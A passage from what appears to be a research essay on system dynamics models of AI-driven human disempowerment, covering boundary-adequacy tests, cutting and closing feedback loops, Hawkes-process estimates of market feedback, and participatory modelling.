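| Pause model (Petillo and colleagues) | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Omitted from the core loops | AI that regulation contains or fails to contain, but not a public that loses its power |
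| Public trust (Lai and colleagues) | Omitted | Omitted | Endogenous | Omitted | Trust that recovers or keeps moving away from its usual level |
| Gradual disempowerment argument | Exogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Either kind of decline, depending on strengths nobody has estimated |
| Sahoo's atrophy model | Exogenous | Exogenous | Omitted | Endogenous | Only a decline, because people can't rebuild lost capacity |
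| US inequality (Moosavihaghighi) | Endogenous, through investment | Exogenous | Only as trust in government | Not among the reported results | Inequality that grows unless someone switches on a policy |
| National control of AI (Clancy and Naugle) | Endogenous, through computing and other resources | Endogenous, as a response to rivals | Omitted | Omitted | An AI race that may stall, but no change in people's hold on the state |

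No row has all four variables inside the boundary. The pause model leaves out people's influence, and the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out the causes of AI progress. Combining the two would let a modeller study whether regulation catches up with AI before people lose the influence that regulation depends on, which neither allows alone.

A model can't show the effects of a loop that its builder left out. No run of the Australian model could have produced a self-reinforcing recession, so the lack of one in its results is not evidence that one won't happen. But including a loop doesn't guarantee that it will have much effect. In Lai and colleagues' model, the loop between trust and controversy is balancing, and very weak at the strengths they simulated. In the climate model by Moore and colleagues, the example that individuals set could tip the whole system but rarely did. A reinforcing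 loop may merely amplify an outside push, as it does in the mixed model, x′ = u + (k − b)x, whenever the feedback strength k is below the recovery rate b.

A result is informative only if the model could have given a different one. Sahoo's model does as badly by this standard as the Australian one, but in the opposite direction, because it leaves out recovery.

### Investment and rivalry

In Moosavihaghighi's model, AI investment raises productivity and profits, which pay for more investment, while automation displaces low-skilled workers and widens inequality. If American firms invest heavily to counter DeepSeek, a Chinese company with cheap AI models, unemployment reaches 6.5% in 2035. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything, reaches 0.52. Under the most favourable policy package, unemployment is 4.3% and the Gini coefficient is 0.42.

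The model treats the policies as scenarios, so it doesn't explain why a government would adopt them. Both scenarios with social policies end with $152 billion of AI investment, although their unemployment and inequality differ. Perhaps Moosavihaghighi set investment separately for each scenario, or perhaps jobs and inequality hardly affect investment. The test labelled "extreme-condition" in the slides only doubles or halves the investment variables. Setting them to zero would have been more useful, because it would show whether inequality keeps rising after the investment stops.

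Clancy and Naugle put state policy inside the boundary, but governments in their model respond only to rival countries. A threat from a rival leads a government to secure more chips, electricity, water and skilled workers for AI, and to attack the rival's supplies. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that this leads to competition, so their diagram can't show how countries might avoid a race. People appear in it as skilled labour, and losing voters' support would not change what a government does.

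### Three tests of a boundary

According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests of system dynamics models in 1980, grouped into tests of structure, behaviour and policy. Each group includes a test of boundary adequacy. In the structural test, the modeller checks whether the model contains everything its purpose requires, at a suitable level of detail. In the behavioural test, the modeller runs the model with and without a plausible addition. In the policy test, the modeller checks whether the addition would change their recommendations.

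Clancy and Naugle's diagram is meant to identify what limits a nation's AI power. They leave out improvements in chip-making and training efficiency to keep the model compact. The diagram fails the structural test if those improvements matter much over the period in question, and they probably do.

For the behavioural test, suppose a country's computing stops growing because it runs out of electricity. Clancy and Naugle expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve and level off. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every year, the same chips can do 32 times as much after five years, so capability keeps rising. The policy test is whether a government should still put power stations first or spend more on researchers.

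Mass and Senge's *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* explains why modellers should judge a link by its effect on the whole model. A common alternative is the t-statistic, which divides an estimate by its standard error. If a modeller estimates k at 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3, the t-statistic is 1.3. This is well short of the 2.3 that the paper gives for 99% confidence, so the modeller might drop the feedback. With u = 1 and b = 0.5, lost influence would then settle at 2 instead of 10. The t-statistic is low here because the data are poor, and it doesn't measure how much the link matters to the model.

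Mass and Senge offer three criteria for whether a link matters: omitting it changes the model's numerical results, its type of behaviour (growth instead of levelling off, for example), or which policy looks best. The right criterion depends on the purpose of the study. For disempowerment, the second and third seem most useful, since a link that moves the result by a few per cent rarely changes what anyone should do.

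However, before the test begins, Mass and Senge also require the model's behaviour to come mainly from its internal structure. That is reasonable for their example, a firm whose slow deliveries drive away customers. Applying this requirement to a model of disempowerment would assume the answer, because the dispute is about whether the causes are internal.

### Cutting a loop

A modeller can measure how much a loop contributes by replacing one of its variables with a recording. The earlier example of lost economic influence (E) and lost political influence (G) can show how, with redistribution left out and u for the push from AI:

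E′ = u + 0.2G − 0.25E

G′ = 0.2E − 0.4G

With u = 1, E settles at 6.67 and G at 3.33, as before. The test has four steps:

1. Run the full model and save the path of G.
2. In the equation for E, replace G with the saved values. The run should come out exactly the same, and if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code.
3. Make the same change to both versions, such as halving u.
4. Compare the responses.

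When u falls to 0.5, E in the full model drops from 6.67 to 3.33. In the cut version it drops only to 4.67, because the recorded political losses don't shrink. Weaker AI therefore lowers E by 2 units directly, and the loop lowers it by another 1.33, or 40% of the total drop.

The cut version can also show whether the loop could sustain a decline. Raising the recorded G by 1 and holding it there raises E by 0.8. The equation for G, which still runs but no longer affects E, then gives a value 0.4 higher than before. The loop returns only 40% of the change, so each round is smaller than the last. If both links had a strength of 0.35 instead of 0.2, the loop would return 123% of the change, and the decline would continue without AI.

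This is more informative than deleting the link. Without the link, E would settle at 4 from the start, and the modeller would be comparing two different histories. In a nonlinear model, the result would also depend on the year of the cut, because a loop that is weak in 2026 may be strong in 2035. If G belongs to several loops, the modeller should replace it only in the equation under test, because replacing it everywhere would disable all of them.

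### Closing a loop

Cutting works only on loops that are already in the model. To test an omission, the modeller picks an exogenous variable, asks what could change it during the period covered, and adds that link with an adjustable strength. At zero strength, the new model should reproduce the old one. The modeller then raises the strength until the conclusion changes, and looks for evidence on whether the real link is that strong.

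The Australian model is a good candidate for testing a boundary. If a shock puts extra people out of work, their number falls by about 20% a year. Suppose we add a loop in which their reduced spending puts other people out of work. The recession becomes self-reinforcing only if every 100 extra underused workers put at least about 20 more out of work each year. At half that strength, a shock of 100,000 still shrinks to about 36,000 after ten years, but a permanent push from AI does twice as much damage as it would without the loop.

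Using this result doesn't require knowing the exact strength of the link. Economists could study towns where a large employer closed and check whether the later job losses were close to 20 per 100.

Lai and colleagues closed a loop in this way when they let baseline controversy depend on trust, and it made little difference. They also note that recommendation algorithms may change who listens to whom as people's trust changes, but their model keeps this fixed. Adding that feedback would make the model nonlinear, so a single eigenvalue would no longer be enough to determine whether trust recovers from every shock.

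### Comparing predictions with a real interruption

Cutting and closing loops shows how a model works, but not whether the world works the same way. Naugle and colleagues list validating causal structure as an open research question for system dynamics. The most direct evidence would come from an event that interrupts a suspected cause. The modeller should write down what each rival model predicts before looking at the outcome.

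The interruption has to last long enough for the difference between versions of the mixed model to be measurable. Six weeks after the push from AI stops, lost influence is at 98.9% of its starting level if k − b = −0.1 and 101.2% if k − b = 0.1. No existing measure of influence could detect such a small gap. After a year, the figures are 90% and 111%.

A change used to test a boundary also has to come from outside the system. Anthropic's delay to its next training run would be a poor test even if it lasted for years, because the company delayed the run in response to the progress of AI and the state of its own safety work. If people's influence then recovered, the cause could be either the delay or the concern that led to it.

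A test could interrupt the loss of human influence, which may be more practical than interrupting AI. Suppose a court orders the welfare offices in one region to restore human review of every decision, for a legal reason unrelated to how dependent those offices are on AI. If losing influence leads to further loss, these offices should afterwards hand fewer new tasks to AI than offices elsewhere. If the pressure to hand over tasks comes entirely from better AI, the rates should be the same. The result would apply only to welfare offices, and competition between regions could obscure the effect, but it would be better evidence about k than another decade of national statistics.

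### Estimating feedback from past data

Moosavihaghighi reports that simulated inequality differs from the historical record by an average of 0.22%, and the simulated unemployment rate by 2.83%. The slides present the first figure as evidence that the model tracks inequality trends effectively. But inequality changes slowly. If a country's Gini coefficient rises from 0.480 to 0.484, repeating last year's value gives an error of only 0.8%. A small error therefore isn't much evidence that the model has the right causes. As Sterman argues, no single test can establish that a model is valid.

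Financial markets offer far better data, yet researchers there still disagree about how much market activity is triggered by earlier activity. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a Hawkes process to 24 million price changes in a US stock-index future between 1998 and 2010. The model's parameter n is the average number of further price changes that each one directly triggers. One outside event therefore leads, on average, to n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) others, out of a total of 1/(1 − n) including the first, so n is also the share of price changes that come from feedback.

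Filimonov and Sornette found that outside information accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 on. The share triggered by earlier price changes, n, therefore rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7, and the number of further changes per outside event rose from 0.4 to more than 2.3. They assumed that the rate of outside events was constant within each window of 10 to 30 minutes and that the influence of each price change faded exponentially.

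Both assumptions drew criticism. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, reports that Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud considered the estimates biased because the influence of past events fades much more slowly than an exponential curve does. Other estimates of n approached 1 as researchers used longer windows. A value near 1 would mean that the market could almost sustain its own activity without any news.

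Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette then let the outside rate vary (*The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, 2019). They allowed extra flexibility only when it improved the fit enough to satisfy a statistical criterion. With this change, they strongly rejected the hypothesis that n equals 1. In a follow-up, Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley found that holding the outside rate constant makes little difference in windows of up to two hours, but can bias n by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days (*Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, 2020). Once the rate can vary, n is usually far from 1 and hardly depends on window length.

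| Treatment of the outside rate | Length of window | Estimated feedback, n |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (Filimonov and Sornette) | 10 to 30 minutes | About 0.3 in 1998, over 0.7 from 2007 |
| Constant (other estimates) | Longer | Approaches 1 |
| Flexible (Wheatley and colleagues) | Various | Strongly rejects 1 |
| Flexible (Sornette and colleagues) | Various, up to months | Usually far from 1, with a bias of up to 0.3 removed |

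The re-estimates don't refute the 2012 result, because its windows were short enough that assuming a constant outside rate caused little error. Feedback in the market was probably strong in 2010 but still below the threshold. The mistake was to treat a slow change in outside conditions over days as feedback.

Estimates based on data about human influence would be much more vulnerable to that mistake. The data might consist of 30 yearly values instead of 24 million events, and the main outside condition, AI capability, has changed enormously over those years. If the true value were 0.7, feedback would roughly triple the effect of an outside push, but an upward bias of 0.3 would raise the estimate to 1, the level at which the decline sustains itself.

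### The price of a wider boundary

Including every plausible loop to let the simulation show which ones matter makes a model's predictions less certain, because each loop needs at least one more number and errors in those numbers add up. Suppose four loops each have a strength of 0.1, give or take 0.03, with u = 1 and b = 0.5. A model with one of them predicts that lost influence settles between 2.3 and 2.7. A model with all four predicts that it either settles at 4.5 or more or never settles. The one-loop model's prediction is more precise, but it is wrong if all four loops are real.

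Wide models are also harder to check. Ten variables have 90 possible one-way links between them, and 20 have 380. Petillo and colleagues, for example, moved some of their model's logic into code because it would have cluttered the diagram. The diagram is easier to read as a result, but a critic who looks only at the diagram may miss an important assumption.

A modeller can also leave something out as an experiment. According to Richardson, in *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, Forrester omitted the suburbs from *Urban Dynamics* to test whether a city could decay without them. If the simulated city had not decayed however he adjusted it, he would have had to conclude that suburbs were crucial. It did decay, so suburbs aren't necessary for urban decay, although they may still have caused much of it in real cities. The same experiment would be worth running on disempowerment. A model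 without any AI progress might still show people losing influence, for instance because voters already struggle to judge information.

Richardson also advises modellers who lack hard data to present as many rival explanations as they can think of. For AI, several small models with different boundaries seem better than one large model. Readers can understand each of them, and if the same policy works best in all of them, the choice of boundary matters less. If the best policy varies, researchers should first study the links that differ between the models. But small models may miss loops that reach the threshold only in combination, so someone still has to check what happens when the models are joined.

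### Who draws the boundary

People affected by AI may know about links that modellers overlook. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) make this case for the design of AI systems in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, arguing that designers should treat as endogenous the beliefs of everyone who funds, builds, uses or is affected by a system. One of their examples is software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Courts want it because they see a need for better decisions. A model that covers only the software and its data leaves out how judges, defendants and families respond to its scores, and Martin and colleagues expect this omission to lead to unfair outcomes.

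One proposal is community-based system dynamics, in which members of a community help draw the causal diagram. This fits Forrester's view that people understand a social system's structure better than its behaviour. Residents and workers would help choose the links, and a computer would calculate the consequences.

Participants can be wrong about causes, and Martin and colleagues stress that every person's causal theory is incomplete. A worker may blame AI for a layoff that high interest rates caused. That belief can still belong in the model because it affects how the worker votes, but the modeller shouldn't add a link from AI to the layoff without other evidence. Wider participation also tends to widen the boundary, with the drawbacks that brings.

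The choice of participants also affects what a model includes. For *Societal Change in the Age of AI*, a 2026 conference paper that models AI investment, inequality, distrust and security threats, the modellers consulted six experts in security, management and inclusion. The paper concludes that including people more fully would stabilise the adoption of AI. Experts on inclusion probably know a lot about why workers distrust AI, but workers might have named causes that the experts didn't think of.

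A further reason to involve the public in modeling disempowerment is that a small group of specialists deciding alone which forms of influence count could leave out the ones other people most want to keep. For example, an economist might include wages and taxes but omit the ability to get a human official to reconsider a decision.

### When the feedback structure changes

All these tests assume that the links between the variables stay the same during a run. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, argues that this leaves out an important kind of change. A new policy can create an agency and a group of supporters, for example, and both can outlive the policy and shape the next one. Adler contrasts two equations:

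x′ = F(x; θ)

x′ = F(x; P(t))

In the first, the variables x change according to rules F and constants θ that the modeller fixed in advance. In the second, P(t) is the set of lasting structures, such as institutions, technologies and strategies, that the system has produced by time t. These structures alter how x changes from then on.

Adler distinguishes three degrees of endogeneity. In an ordinary system dynamics model, behaviour arises from a fixed set of loops. In many evolutionary models, the mix of competing structures also changes. In the models Adler wants to build, structures that last can change the loops themselves.

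In Adler's own simulation, patterns form at random, last for a while and disappear. When some patterns last longer than others, the longer-lasting ones accumulate and take part in more of the later combinations, so a few come to dominate. When all patterns last equally long, the population stays varied. This shows that persistence alone can produce selection, but Adler acknowledges that it doesn't demonstrate an endless supply of new structures.

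A simpler proposal is to take an existing model, add a structure it lacks, and see whether the addition disappears, coexists with the existing structure or reorganises the system. In the mixed model with u = 1, k = 0.4 and b = 0.5, lost influence settles at 10. Suppose an AI industry lobby forms. It gains 0.05 units of strength a year for each unit of influence that people have lost, and each unit of its strength reduces their influence by another 0.1 units a year. The lobby's effect depends on how quickly its strength fades. If it fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, lost influence settles at 11.1. At a rate of 0.1 it settles at 20, and at 0.05 it never settles.

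The modeller still has to think of the lobby. Adler's more ambitious version would generate new structures during the run, but Adler accepts that someone must first specify what they can consist of and how they combine. Those rules, rather than a list of variables, would then set the boundary, which may make it harder to see. No one has yet shown that the approach finds weaknesses in established system dynamics models that ordinary sensitivity analysis misses, and Adler lists this as a task for future research.

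The proposal is most useful for structures that people can already imagine but current models exclude, such as a market in which AI systems buy mainly from one another. In a model where firms can sell only to human consumers, mass unemployment must eventually hurt the firms that caused it. If the model included this market, those firms' sales could keep growing while people's spending fell, which would remove the balancing loop that had protected workers.
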